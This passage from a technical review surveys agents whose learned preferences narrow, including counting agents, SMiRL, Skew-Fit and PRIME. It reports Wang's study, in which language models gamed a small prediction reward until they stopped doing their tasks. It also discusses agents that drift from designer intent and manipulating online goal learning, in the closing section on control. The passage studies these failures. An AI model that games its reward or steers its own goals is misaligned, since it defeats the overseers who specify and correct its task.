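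The delay is roughly what the settings imply. The simulation caps every preference at 2. If the fit had been perfect before the reversal, each visit afterwards would lower the preference by about 0.019, so it would fall from the cap to zero in about 105 visits. A higher cap or a lower learning rate would have made the old preference last longer.

The agents on the frozen lake wouldn't recover this way. Liu's update can be negative, whereas every fall into the hole adds to the hole-seeker's count. The cap also helps because it limits how much past experience the agent has to outweigh, and Dirichlet counts have no such limit.

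In the last part of the study, Liu used the language model DeepSeek-Chat to generate dialogue for the simulated personalities. In interviews, agents from the learning groups described themselves in more varied words than the controls did, with an average overlap between transcripts of 0.27, against 0.39 for the controls, over 10 groups of each kind. In discussions about whether to leave a habitat that was running out of supplies, the learning groups also tended to have an outsider whom most of the others disagreed with.

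But the prompts told each agent its dominant disposition and its trait scores, and instructed it to speak accordingly. The dispositions came from the numerical simulation alone, and nothing the language model said changed them. In the discussion that Liu prints in full, all five agents named the impulsive one as the member they agreed with least. The impulsive agent voted against itself for being impulsive. The transcripts are good evidence that a language model will keep to a character description in its prompt, but they add nothing to the evidence that agents develop preferences of their own.

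## Agents rewarded for familiar or predictable observations

Other researchers have built agents that seek familiar or predictable observations, though none of these agents has the same feedback loop between experience and preference as a counting agent. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated infant a preference for the sensations it had experienced most often. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching states that resembled earlier ones. Wang rewarded language models for predicting what they would observe next.

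| Agent | What it seeks | Which experience matters | Does experience change the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | Outcomes it has met often | Everything since it started | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | Touches and postures it has met often | Mostly random movement, or a selection by the researchers | Yes |
| Berseth and colleagues | States like those earlier in the episode | The current episode | Only until the episode ends |
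| Wang | Correct predictions | The current and previous predictions | No |

In the last two rows, a person wrote the reward rule, and it never changes. Those results can show where an agent ends up when it is rewarded for familiar or predictable observations, but they can't show that its own history would lead it to prefer them.

### A preference for ordinary sensations

Kim and colleagues divide an agent's observations into two kinds. Some matter for survival, such as blood sugar or battery level, and the designer fixes the preference for these. The rest can vary without endangering the agent, and it learns a preference for them from its own experience, which the paper calls a self-prior. The expected free energy then has a separate term for each:

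G ≈ −E[log P(*o*_fixed)] − E[log P(*o*_learned)] − (information about hidden states) − (a bonus for varied actions).

The split assumes the two preferences are independent, so the planner adds their logarithms. Suppose the fixed preference makes a charged battery 99 times as probable as a flat one, and the agent has to choose between a charged battery in an unfamiliar place and a flat battery in a familiar one. It will choose the flat battery once the familiar place has more than 99 times as many counts as the unfamiliar one. Experience can therefore outweigh a fixed preference even though it can't change it. The experiments don't test this, because Kim and colleagues left out the fixed term to isolate the learned one.

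In the simpler simulation, the infant's right hand moves among five positions, three of which are over touch sensors on its left arm. The hand activates whichever sensor it is over, and a sticker continuously activates the sensor beneath it. Each observation combines the hand's position with the pattern of touches, which gives 40 possibilities. The agent already knows exactly what its actions do, so it has nothing to learn about the world and epistemic value plays no part.

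At first the preference was uniform, and the agent ignored a sticker on its arm. It then made 10,000 random movements without a sticker. When a sticker appeared at position 1, the agent moved its hand there, and when the sticker moved to position 3, the agent moved its hand there too.

Suppose every observation starts with one count, and random movement adds about 2,000 counts to each of the five ordinary combinations, such as "hand at 1, touch at 1" or "hand at 4, no touch". The agent then prefers each of these by 7.6 nats over any combination it has never observed. With a sticker at position 1, four of the five hand positions produce a new combination. Only covering the sticker produces a familiar one, because it feels the same as touching the bare arm. The agent can't remove the sticker in this version, so it covers it.

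### Getting used to the sticker

Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 random movements. Afterwards, the agent still reached for a sticker at position 1 but no longer responded consistently to one at position 3. It had got used to that sticker, much as the creature in the dark room got used to darkness.

This result is better evidence of drift toward the familiar than the frozen-lake results. The world model was accurate and never changed, so better knowledge of one sticker position can't explain the difference. The same stimulus produced different behaviour because the learned preference had changed. However, Kim and colleagues illustrate the result with example runs rather than counts across many agents.

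Another test would be to remove the familiar sticker. Across all 30,000 movements, the agent would have counted "hand at 3, touch at 3" about 6,000 times and each of the other ordinary combinations only 2,000 times. It should therefore tend to keep its hand at position 3, touching the place where the sticker used to be.

The agent moved at random while its preference was forming, so the experiment doesn't include the self-reinforcing loop. If the agent had acted on its preference during those 20,000 steps, it would have kept its hand over the sticker almost the whole time. Nearly all the new counts would have gone to a combination that was already familiar, and the sticker would have stayed unfamiliar whenever its hand was elsewhere. The agent got used to the sticker only because it wasn't trying to avoid the unfamiliar sensation.

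In a more realistic simulation, the agent controlled the angles of its right shoulder and elbow and the height of its hand, and its left forearm had a grid of 2,400 touch readings. A neural network estimated the probability of each combination of touch and posture. The agent could remove a sticker by holding its hand on it for ten steps.

Kim and colleagues tested each of eight training runs in eight environment settings. They report that the agent reached for the sticker whenever one was present and kept touching it until it came off. Expected free energy fell as the hand reached the sticker and was lowest after the sticker came off. They chose the run they picture because it shows the reaching clearly.

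The agent also reached when its hand was away from the arm at the start. This suggests it had learned how touch and posture go together, because an agent with a preference based on touch alone would have treated the sticker as an ordinary hand on the arm.

However, the researchers largely determined what this agent preferred. Half of the episodes they collected included a sticker, but they trained the preference on a selection in which only about 5 per cent did. If the agent had learned from all the episodes, stickers would have been about as familiar as a bare arm. Kim and colleagues regard a motivation as intrinsic when the agent sets its own standard, and by that definition the selection made the agent's motivation partly extrinsic. They acknowledge that fixing the proportion made it hard to study how a preference changes over time.

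The paper on the self-prior describes it as a motivation to preserve familiar sensations. It presents the persistence of this motivation as an advantage over curiosity, which fades once the agent has little left to learn. The same persistence would also keep an agent in a dark room it had got used to, but the paper doesn't discuss this dark-room objection.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent could overreact to small changes if it learns the preference too quickly, and be indifferent to them if it learns too slowly. They didn't vary the learning rate to test this. Counting suggests that fast learning could also have the opposite effect, because the agent would get used to a sticker sooner.

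### Keeping one episode orderly

SMiRL stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives the reward

*r* = log P(current state),

where P is a model fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode. The agent then adds the new state to its record and updates the model. When the next episode begins, the record is empty again. (For images, Berseth and colleagues also used a network that compresses them, which kept learning across episodes.)

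The policy, the network that chooses actions, carries over from one episode to the next. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the total reward, so the agent can learn which kinds of behaviour keep an episode predictable. But the agent doesn't build up a lifelong preference for particular states.

To see the difference, put the agent back in the house with a kitchen, a hall and an attic. Suppose its model counts visits, starts with one count per room, and adds one after each of the episode's ten steps. The total surprise then depends only on how the steps are divided:

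| Steps in each room | Total surprise over the episode |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 4.19 nats |
| 7, 3, 0 | 8.98 nats |
| 7, 2, 1 | 10.08 nats |
| 4, 3, 3 | 12.53 nats |

It makes no difference which room the agent spends the ten steps in. The best policy is to stay wherever the episode starts, so an agent that starts in the attic should stay there, even after a thousand episodes in the kitchen. An agent that keeps its counts from one episode to the next might leave for the kitchen.

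The SMiRL agent also learns to plan for changes in its own model. Pepper holds its preference fixed while it plans an episode, but a SMiRL policy receives the model's current parameters and the number of steps so far. It can therefore learn to accept some surprise now in return for less later. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter takes the robot through unfamiliar states, but conditions are more predictable inside than outside.

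### Useful behaviour in unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly unless the agent acts:

| Environment | What causes disorder | What can restore order |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | New blocks keep piling up | Completing rows |
| Two Doom scenarios | Enemies throw fireballs | Avoiding damage |
| Haunted house | Enemies chase the agent | Reaching a room they can't enter |
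| Simulated humanoid | A cliff, a moving platform, or random forces and thrown objects | Staying upright |

The SMiRL paper reports that agents with no task reward learned to play Tetris and Doom, escape enemies and keep a humanoid from falling. Adding the SMiRL reward to the task reward also sped up learning, and helped more than rewarding novelty did.

The haunted house most clearly tests whether an agent will accept surprise for a later benefit. The doors move between episodes, so the agent has to pass through unfamiliar states to reach the safe room. An agent that minimised only the surprise of its next step would have little incentive to start moving towards it.

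These behaviours are useful because disorder usually accompanies failure in these environments. As blocks pile up, they keep forming new arrangements, while clearing rows returns the board to something like its earlier state. The reward isn't defined in terms of rows, but completing them is a good way to earn it. The same reward would be much less helpful in a task that required the agent to create something new.

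A log probability is never positive, so an agent could reduce its total surprise by dying early if death ended the episode. Berseth and colleagues measure performance in Tetris by the number of deaths per episode, which implies that play continues after a loss, so the agent can't shorten an episode by dying.

Berseth and colleagues expect that in a quiet environment, by contrast, the agent may keep its experience predictable trivially, such as by staying still. They suggest measuring how stable an environment is by comparing a policy that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty, and one that acts at random. If the random policy's states are almost as predictable as those of the surprise minimiser, the environment is stable, and minimising surprise requires little skill.

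Instability affects SMiRL and Pepper differently. Sajid and colleagues found that Pepper explored more when the lake changed, at least up to a point. A SMiRL agent instead learns to prevent or avoid the changes. A novelty-seeking agent in the same environment may do neither, because the changes give it new things to observe.

### Language models that made their surroundings predictable

Wang gives the most detailed recent evidence that agents drift toward trivially predictable observations. The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026 with 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished. Wang registered predictions before the results came in, and some were wrong.

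The main experiments used Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks. An episode lasted up to 50 steps, and the model received 10 points for completing the task and none for failing. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as where it would be and whether any objects would be visible. A fixed rule scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the model received 0.1 times the change in score since the previous step.

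The prediction reward looks harmless because it can never exceed 0.1 over a whole episode, compared with 10 for completing the task. It is limited because the changes in score add up to the difference between the first score and the last. For example, if the scores are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, the changes are +0.5 and −0.2, which add up to the difference between 0.4 and 0.7.

Yet every ALFWorld run that kept this reward with the standard normalisation collapsed:

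| Model size | First test with no successes | Final success rate | Final rate without the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Step 30 | 0% | 17.9% |
| 4 billion | Step 85 | 0.7% | 42.9% |
| 8 billion | Step 65 | 0% | 45.0% |

The two larger models improved at first, reaching success rates of 34 and 41 per cent, but then declined. By the end, all three models predicted their next observation almost perfectly and used all 50 steps without completing the task.

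Wang compared a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model with a healthy one over 12 episodes each. The collapsed model visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode and repeated its previous action 93 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 locations and 21 per cent for the healthy model. The collapsed model also made fewer invalid moves, so someone checking only whether the models followed the rules would have rated it the better agent.

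These models ended up improving their predictions by making their own experience simpler rather than by learning more about the house. Wang also points to an earlier active inference agent, studied by Champion and colleagues (2024), that mastered a single repeated action.

### How a tiny reward came to dominate

The collapse depended on how the training method compared attempts. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model try the same task several times and then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

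advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts, A to D, earn prediction rewards of 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0. The table shows their advantages if all four fail at the task and if only D succeeds, which earns it another 10 points.

| Attempt | All fail, standard method | All fail, no division | D succeeds, standard method | D succeeds, no division |
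|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +0.02 | −0.57 | −2.48 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −2.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −2.50 |
| D | −1.41 | −0.02 | +1.73 | +7.48 |

When one attempt succeeds, the prediction rewards hardly matter under either method. When all the attempts fail, the standard deviation is only 0.014, and dividing by it turns a difference of 0.02 into an advantage of 1.41, almost as large as the advantage for completing the task when the other attempts fail.

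Making the prediction reward smaller doesn't help. If *s* is an attempt's prediction score before scaling and λ is the scaling factor, then in a group where every attempt fails,

advantage = λ(*s* − average *s*) / (λ × standard deviation of *s*).

The two λs cancel, though not exactly in practice, because a small penalty for invalid actions also contributes to the differences between attempts. Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed, with similar advantages despite the tenfold range.

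The real calculation was more extreme than the four-attempt example. It pooled the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, and gave some steps advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative. The limit of 0.1 on the episode's total did not prevent this, because the normalisation used the changes at each step before they could cancel out.

The result was a feedback loop. As the model's behaviour became more predictable, it completed fewer tasks, so more groups consisted entirely of failures. The prediction reward had more influence in those groups, which made the model's behaviour even more predictable. In the two runs where Wang recorded the proportion of all-failing groups, it rose to 100 per cent and stayed there.

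In a counting agent's loop, the goal itself changes. Here the reward rule stayed the same, and the model's failures removed the competing reward.

### Removing the division, and other controls

When Wang subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter model with the prediction reward no longer collapsed. Its success rate near the end of training was 51.6 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for an ordinary run without the prediction reward. Without the division, a tiny difference in prediction reward stays tiny, and completing the task is still worth hundreds of times as much.

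The prediction reward didn't contribute to the recovery. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6 per cent. In the final test on 140 tasks, this run scored 57.9 per cent and the run with the prediction reward scored 52.9 per cent. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Several other runs help identify the cause:

- Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented collapse, although success near the end of training reached only 39.6 per cent.
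- Replacing the prediction reward with random numbers of similar variability reduced success to 23.4 per cent, but the model didn't settle at zero. Amplified noise was harmful, but it didn't give the model anything it could increase by repeating itself.
- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4 to 1.0 per cent in the easier version and from 29.2 to 0.5 per cent in the harder one. Removing the division restored it to 59.4 per cent in the easier version.
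- Three training methods that don't divide by a group's own standard deviation avoided collapse with the same prediction reward. One that kept the division collapsed.

Wang also notes that Bereket and Leskovec (2025) separately found that removing this division corrected overconfidence in models trained on outcomes that depend on chance.

Removing the cause after a collapse didn't reverse it. Wang took a model that had been collapsed for 70 training steps, stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and trained it for another 50 steps. The model still failed every task in all 11 tests. By then the prediction reward had almost disappeared, because it rewards changes in accuracy and the accuracy was already perfect. But every attempt at the task failed, so training had no successes to reinforce. Reducing the prediction reward to zero early, while the model was still improving, did prevent collapse.

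Wang also tested a warning sign that combined less varied choices, prediction accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and episodes close to the maximum length. It flagged three collapses that Wang hadn't used to set the thresholds, 13 to 73 training steps in advance, and raised one false alarm in 11 runs that didn't collapse.

Separate experiments suggest that learning to predict wasn't itself the problem. Wang trained some models on the correct predictions as text, without rewarding accuracy. At 4 billion parameters, none of these models collapsed, and most completed more tasks than the ordinary runs. But training on shuffled predictions or random words helped at least as much on average, so the benefit probably didn't come from knowing more about the environment. At 8 billion parameters, two of the three runs trained on correct predictions collapsed, so the division can't explain every collapse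 in the study.

Most of the control experiments were run only once, all the main comparisons used one family of models, and training was shorter than usual for ALFWorld. The collapse itself is much better supported, because it occurred at three model sizes and in two environments. But it doesn't show that every reward for prediction is dangerous, since Wang cites another project that succeeded in ALFWorld by rewarding a looser match between predicted and actual observations.

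### A reward for confidence

One of Wang's runs rewarded the model for its reported confidence instead of its accuracy. Its confidence rose to the maximum almost immediately, but the model didn't collapse. Near the end of training, its success rate was 49.5 per cent, the same as the ordinary run's. In the final test, its success rate fell to 38.6 per cent, compared with an average of 44.1 per cent for three ordinary runs, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the reward did any harm.

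Wang's explanation is that the model soon reported full confidence on every attempt, which left no differences for the normalisation to amplify. Making its surroundings more predictable would also not have increased its reward, because it could report full confidence wherever it was. A reward for confidence that depended on what the model observed might have a different effect, because the model would then have to change its situation, or its beliefs about it, to earn more.

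## Ways to keep learned preferences from narrowing

To keep a counting agent's preferences from narrowing, a designer could interrupt the loop between visits, counts, preferences and plans at any step. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tested the simplest change, forgetting, on their Pepper agents. The other methods below come from work on agents with different learning rules, so their effects on a counting agent are partly inferred. Calculations with no named source are this report's own.

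### Forgetting old visits

In a smaller version of the Pepper experiment, Sajid and colleagues discarded the agents' learned preferences every five episodes. Five agents with preferences over hidden states ran for 50 episodes on the frozen lake, at the same levels of volatility as before. The agents learned preferences and then unlearned them. On the static lake, for example, a preference for hidden-state category 24 slowly gave way to one for category 11. Exploration no longer peaked at 50 per cent volatility and had only a slight, roughly linear relationship with volatility. Sajid and colleagues conclude that removing old counts keeps agents exploring.

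However, their measure of exploration is how far an agent's path differs between episodes. An agent that fixates on one spot for five episodes and then on another would score well. These agents also encountered only a small part of the range of hidden states covered in the main experiment, which doesn't suggest that they roamed widely.

If all 250 steps in five episodes fall into one category and each adds one count, that category leads any unvisited one by ln 251, or 5.5 nats. Without forgetting, the lead after all 50 episodes would be 7.8 nats. Forgetting at this rate therefore limits how long a preference lasts much more than how strong it gets.

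Forgetting can even cause lock-in. Suppose an agent with γ = 1 chooses between the kitchen and the hall in proportion to how often it went to each in its last 100 visits, and has no other counts. If all 100 were to the kitchen, the hall's count is zero and the agent can never go back to the hall. Whatever the starting mixture, chance eventually fills the window with visits to a single room. From an even mixture, this takes about 3,500 visits on average, and doubling the window makes it take about four times as long. With the same γ, an agent that remembered every visit would keep returning to both rooms.

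A permanent minimum count for each room prevents this. With a minimum of 1 and a window full of kitchen visits, the agent still has a 1 in 102 chance of choosing the hall. The size of the minimum determines how varied its visits are:

| Permanent count for each room | Share of time with over 90% of the window on one room |
|---|---|
| 0 | Eventually 100% |
| 0.1 | About 81% |
| 1 | About 20% |
| 10 | Almost none |

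The minimum helps less if the agent strictly favors the best plan. At γ = 2, a minimum of 1 gives the hall a chance of only about 1 in 10,000 once the window is full of kitchen visits. If the agent always picks the best plan, the minimum alone is never enough to make it visit the hall. Without forgetting, the kitchen's lead has no limit, but the minimum caps it at ln 101, or 4.6 nats, so information worth more than that can always draw the agent away.

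### Giving rare states more weight

A designer can also change how much each visit counts instead of discarding visits. Some robots choose practice goals from the states they have already visited, which creates a similar loop because common states become common goals. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) simulated such an agent in a building with four rooms. When the agent drew goals evenly from its past experience, it mostly chose places near its starting point. When earlier methods were used to train a simulated robot arm to open a door, they ended up choosing only goals in which the door was closed.

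Skew-Fit gives rarely visited states more weight. If *q*(*s*) is the agent's estimate of how often state *s* occurs, each visit to *s* gets the weight

*w*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)^ρ, with ρ below zero.

The agent trains its next goal distribution on the weighted visits. If its estimate is accurate, it chooses each state as a goal with probability proportional to that state's share of visits raised to the power 1 + ρ. (Pong and colleagues call the exponent α rather than ρ, but α already stands for the learning rate here.)

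Suppose the agent in the house has made 90 visits to the kitchen, nine to the hall and one to the attic:

| | Kitchen | Hall | Attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Weight of each visit at ρ = −0.5 | 1.05 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Share of goals after one round | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Share of goals after three rounds | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Share of goals after one round at ρ = −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

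The rounds at ρ = −0.5 assume the agent always reaches its goals. Setting ρ to −1 evens out the goals immediately, but it depends heavily on the estimates for rare states, which are the least reliable. Values closer to zero are slower and safer, although −1 worked well in the experiments.

Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to an even spread over all reachable states, given unlimited samples and a well-behaved learning process. The agent must have some chance of reaching every state, and the states it reaches must be at least as varied as its goals. Otherwise it could set diverse goals, ignore them and stay where it was. A small enough correction still increases variety when the estimate *q* is inexact, as long as *q* tends to be higher for more common states.

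In the urn model, this correction is equivalent to lowering the choice precision. A counting agent that weighted its counts this way would choose rooms with an exponent of γ(1 + ρ) instead of γ. At γ = 2, any ρ below −0.5 brings the exponent below 1, and visits even out in the long run. An agent that always picks the best plan would still choose the kitchen unless ρ was −1 or lower, because a milder correction shrinks the kitchen's lead without eliminating it.

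Skew-Fit also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to open a door from camera images without a task reward. The arm opened the door occasionally after three hours of practice and almost every time after five and a half. When trained without the reweighting, it began to open the door only after five hours. Pong and colleagues trained one agent with each method, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

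Reweighting can't add weight to a state the agent has never encountered, so the agent still needs chance or curiosity to find new ones. Reweighting could also favour meaningless variety. If the robot could see a screen of static, every frame would count as a rare state.

### Getting stuck on noise

Agents that seek surprise can get stuck indefinitely watching a television that shows static, because they can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, the opposite of the dark-room problem.

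Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, trace both problems to one formula. If each observation can come from only one state, then

H(observations) = average H(observations within a state) + H(states).

The first term, the emission entropy, measures how unpredictable the observations are in a given state. The second measures how widely the agent spreads its visits. Suppose a house has two rooms that never change and a third with a television that shows 1,000 equally likely patterns. The third room's emission entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while spreading visits evenly over the three rooms adds at most 1.1 nats.

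Fickinger and colleagues calculate that an agent that maximises the total will visit each state in proportion to e^*h*, where *h* is the state's emission entropy. If it can move freely, it will spend 99.8 per cent of its time with the television. An agent that minimises the total will stay in one of the quiet rooms.

An agent that minimizes expected free energy can still fall into the trap. The creature in the unpredictable garden kept gaining information from every look, although it had nothing left to learn about how the garden worked. If such an agent had flat preferences, it would value the television above everything else in the house.

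A narrow preference can protect an agent from noise. On the lake that changed at every step, Sajid and colleagues' agents went straight to the nearer of their two preferred locations, which the researchers compare to ignoring a noisy television. A designer who weakens such preferences may therefore need another defence against noise.

### Two policies with opposite aims

Fickinger and colleagues counter narrowing by having two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy earns a SMiRL-style reward for predictable observations. The Explore policy earns the negative of the total reward Control receives on the next turn. Explore is therefore rewarded for leaving the agent where Control will have difficulty making observations predictable. It gains nothing by taking the agent to the television if Control can easily move the agent away.

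They define a dark room as a state with the lowest emission entropy in the environment:

H(O | S = *s*) = min over all states *s*′ of H(O | S = *s*′).

This definition is relative, so every finite environment has at least one dark room, even if its quietest state is fairly noisy. The definition also doesn't depend on the agent's history, so a dark room is predictable but need not be familiar to the agent.

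Their theorem assumes that each observation identifies the state it came from. It also assumes that Control can reach some dark room from any state with certainty, in exactly the T steps that its turn lasts, and that the agent can get back in a similar time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Control does best by ending its turn in a dark room, and it always can.
2. All dark rooms have the same emission entropy, so Explore can't increase that part of the total.
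3. Explore can therefore increase the total only by making Control's turns end in a wider variety of dark rooms.
4. Every state has a dark room within T steps, so these visits bring the agent within T steps of every state.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will visit every state. If one dark cupboard is within T steps of every room, an agent that always ends Control's turn in the cupboard satisfies the theorem's conclusion. The theorem also describes the best possible play, which training may not find.

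In simulated four-room buildings with dark rooms and flashing lights, the two-policy agent visited more rooms than SMiRL, a novelty-seeking agent and another two-policy method. In a separate test, the Control policy first learned to go to the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to return to the noisy room and get as far from the door as it could, and Control responded by learning to lock the door. Locking the door is an impressive skill, but it also makes further exploration harder. According to the paper's appendix, the plots show the best three of six runs for each method, so they don't indicate how reliably each method works.

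Control's model resets every episode, so these experiments can't show whether an opponent could overcome years of accumulated counts. A counting agent's learned preference could take Control's role, but the agent would still need an Explore policy strong enough to shift that preference.

### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Explore and Control alternate on a fixed schedule. So does a later method by Zhao and colleagues (2022), which trains one agent in two sets of skills, one for seeking surprise and one for avoiding it. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead let the agent choose between the two aims at the start of each episode. It uses a bandit algorithm, which favours the option that has paid better so far but keeps trying the other. The payoff is

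|H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random),

where H(agent) is the entropy of the states the agent visited and H(random) is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. A large difference in either direction suggests that the agent is controlling how varied its experience is. If random behaviour gives 10 nats, seeking surprise gives 13 and avoiding it gives 6, the payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent will come to favour avoiding surprise.

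Hugessen and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds. In a static maze, the agent chose to seek surprise and found the exit, whereas an agent that always avoided surprise stood still. In Tetris, it chose to avoid surprise and learned to keep the game going. In a large field of randomly moving butterflies, it again avoided surprise and caught more than half of them, since catching a butterfly removes a source of disorder.

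The method avoids committing to one aim in advance, but it still rewards or penalises surprise itself. An agent could get a large reward by watching static, since its observations would then vary far more than those of an agent wandering at random. Because its aim changes, the agent must also learn from a reward that keeps changing, even when its environment doesn't.

### Rewarding only what the agent can learn

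Another approach is to strengthen epistemic value, particularly the novelty bonus. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simulated rat in an unfamiliar maze visited nearly every location within 64 moves when it had the novelty bonus, but did not explore without it.

The bonus usually fades as the agent learns. In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), an agent could either try a gate with an unknown destination or consult a useful cue. It tried the gate often at first, then switched to the cue as the error in its belief about the gate fell from 0.83 to 0.18. Another agent, whose counts for the gate reset after each trial, kept trying the gate indefinitely. Forgetting can keep an agent curious, but here it also kept the agent from retaining what it learned about the world.

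A designer can also make curiosity less sensitive to noise. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) focuses on curiosity about hidden states. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, go further with a method called PRIME. It rewards the agent for resolving uncertainty about how the world works and penalises randomness that no amount of learning could remove:

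score = (information about the model) − λ × (irreducible uncertainty about the next state).

The information equals the total uncertainty about the next state minus the irreducible part. Suppose one door always leads to the same room, but the agent doesn't know which of two rooms it is. The agent's uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it reducible, so the door scores 0.69. After one try, the score drops to zero. The agent knows that a second door leads to one of two rooms at random each time. The uncertainty is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is irreducible. With λ = 0.5, this door scores −0.35, however often the agent uses it.

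PRIME approximates this score in three steps:

- It estimates the information from visit counts, so the bonus for an action shrinks each time the agent tries it. With the published settings, the bonus after 99 tries is about a sixtieth of what it was at the start.
- It estimates the irreducible uncertainty from how much the next state varies, but reduces or waives the penalty if the next few steps lead somewhere the agent could still learn from.
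- It freezes the quantities that define the reward for 1,000 steps at a time, then updates them.

The freeze keeps the reward for an action in a given state the same within each window, so the agent isn't learning from a moving target. Furutanpey and Dustdar prove that the learning problem then has a single solution. However, the reward becomes out of date during the window and can jump when the next one begins. Pepper's preferences are also fixed between updates, but each of its updates strengthens the habit.

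Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME on small versions of the butterfly field and the maze, with 15 runs of each and the same settings for both:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best maze success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 93% |

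The disagreement agent seeks places where its models make different predictions. Random network distillation rewards an agent for observations for which it can't yet predict a fixed random network's output. PRIME did reasonably well in both environments, but so did random network distillation, which should be more vulnerable to noise. The test probably wasn't noisy enough to show a difference between them, because the butterflies that supply the randomness don't come back once caught. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that PRIME avoids noise, and they leave a comparison with the switching methods to later work.

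The maze figures are also the best averages over any 20 consecutive episodes. By the end of training, PRIME's success rate had fallen to 4 per cent, and the rates of the other agents without a task reward had fallen too. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this, because an agent that knows the maze has no further reason to reach the exit. They suggest saving the agent when its success rate peaks.

At that stage only the noise penalty remains, and it favours actions with predictable results. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that this isn't the dark-room problem, because the agent has no incentive to make its own visits less varied. But in a house with one quiet room and several noisy ones, the penalty would still favour staying in the quiet room, so PRIME delays narrowing but doesn't rule it out.

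### Variety without correctness

Hugessen and colleagues' agent did worse at catching butterflies when the field was small. In the small field, seeking surprise and avoiding it changed the entropy by about the same amount. The agent settled on seeking surprise, so it left the butterflies alone, while even a random agent caught most of them. The agent's bandit had correctly found a way to control how varied its experience was, but its reward did not favor catching butterflies over avoiding them.

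PRIME's success with butterflies depended partly on what its designers chose to count. Its visit counts recorded the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not where the butterflies were. Each catch therefore made familiar squares count as new, which gave the agent a reason to catch another butterfly. Furutanpey and Dustdar justify leaving out the butterflies' positions by arguing that random movement teaches the agent nothing. Even so, the same curiosity could have rewarded something else if the designers had counted different things.

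How much this matters depends on what the variety is for. A Skew-Fit robot practises many goals so that a person can later tell it which one to pursue, and it loses only time by practising with the door closed. A counting agent, by contrast, already acts on its preference as its goal. On the frozen lake, a large enough permanent count would stop the hole-seeker from giving up on the Frisbee, but it would also send the Frisbee-seeker back to the hole.

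## What this means for controlling such agents and specifying their goals

Learning preferences by counting may give an agent a goal its designer did not intend. Sajid and colleagues list this as a limitation of Pepper, which has no reward function. They call the reward function "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can control an agent or define its task. They therefore advise against using Pepper where someone needs to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles. They add that anyone who did use it there would have to establish precise preferences under supervision.

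In the 2019 study, Sajid and colleagues were less concerned about control because they judged an agent by whether it behaved consistently. They describe the ultimate goal in active inference as keeping a "coherent phenotype" (a stable set of characteristics) and persisting over time, and say that hole-seeking agents achieve this. But they accept that for someone trying to solve a problem defined by a reward function, it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives".

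### Two standards of success

The two papers judge agents by different standards, and the standards can disagree:

| Agent on the frozen lake | Is its behaviour consistent? | Does it do what the designer wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Frisbee-seeker | Yes | Yes |
| Hole-seeker | Yes | No |
| Agent with permanently flat preferences | No | About half the time |
| Hole-seeker during retraining | No | More and more often |

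An observer can measure an agent's consistency by comparing its paths across episodes. To measure control, the observer must also know what the designer wanted the agent to do.

Consistency is a poor standard for a designer because an improvement counts as a disturbance. The hole-seeker in the last row, for example, does worse by this standard while someone is correcting it. Consistency is a reasonable standard for a scientist who wants to explain how habits form, including bad ones. The Pepper paper mentions kleptomania as a habit that may conflict with a person's objective goals.

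### Goals that the agent's own actions can change

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal, worth 10 points to a child who has adopted it, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has adopted that. The child therefore scores better if the answer is "banker". Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say:

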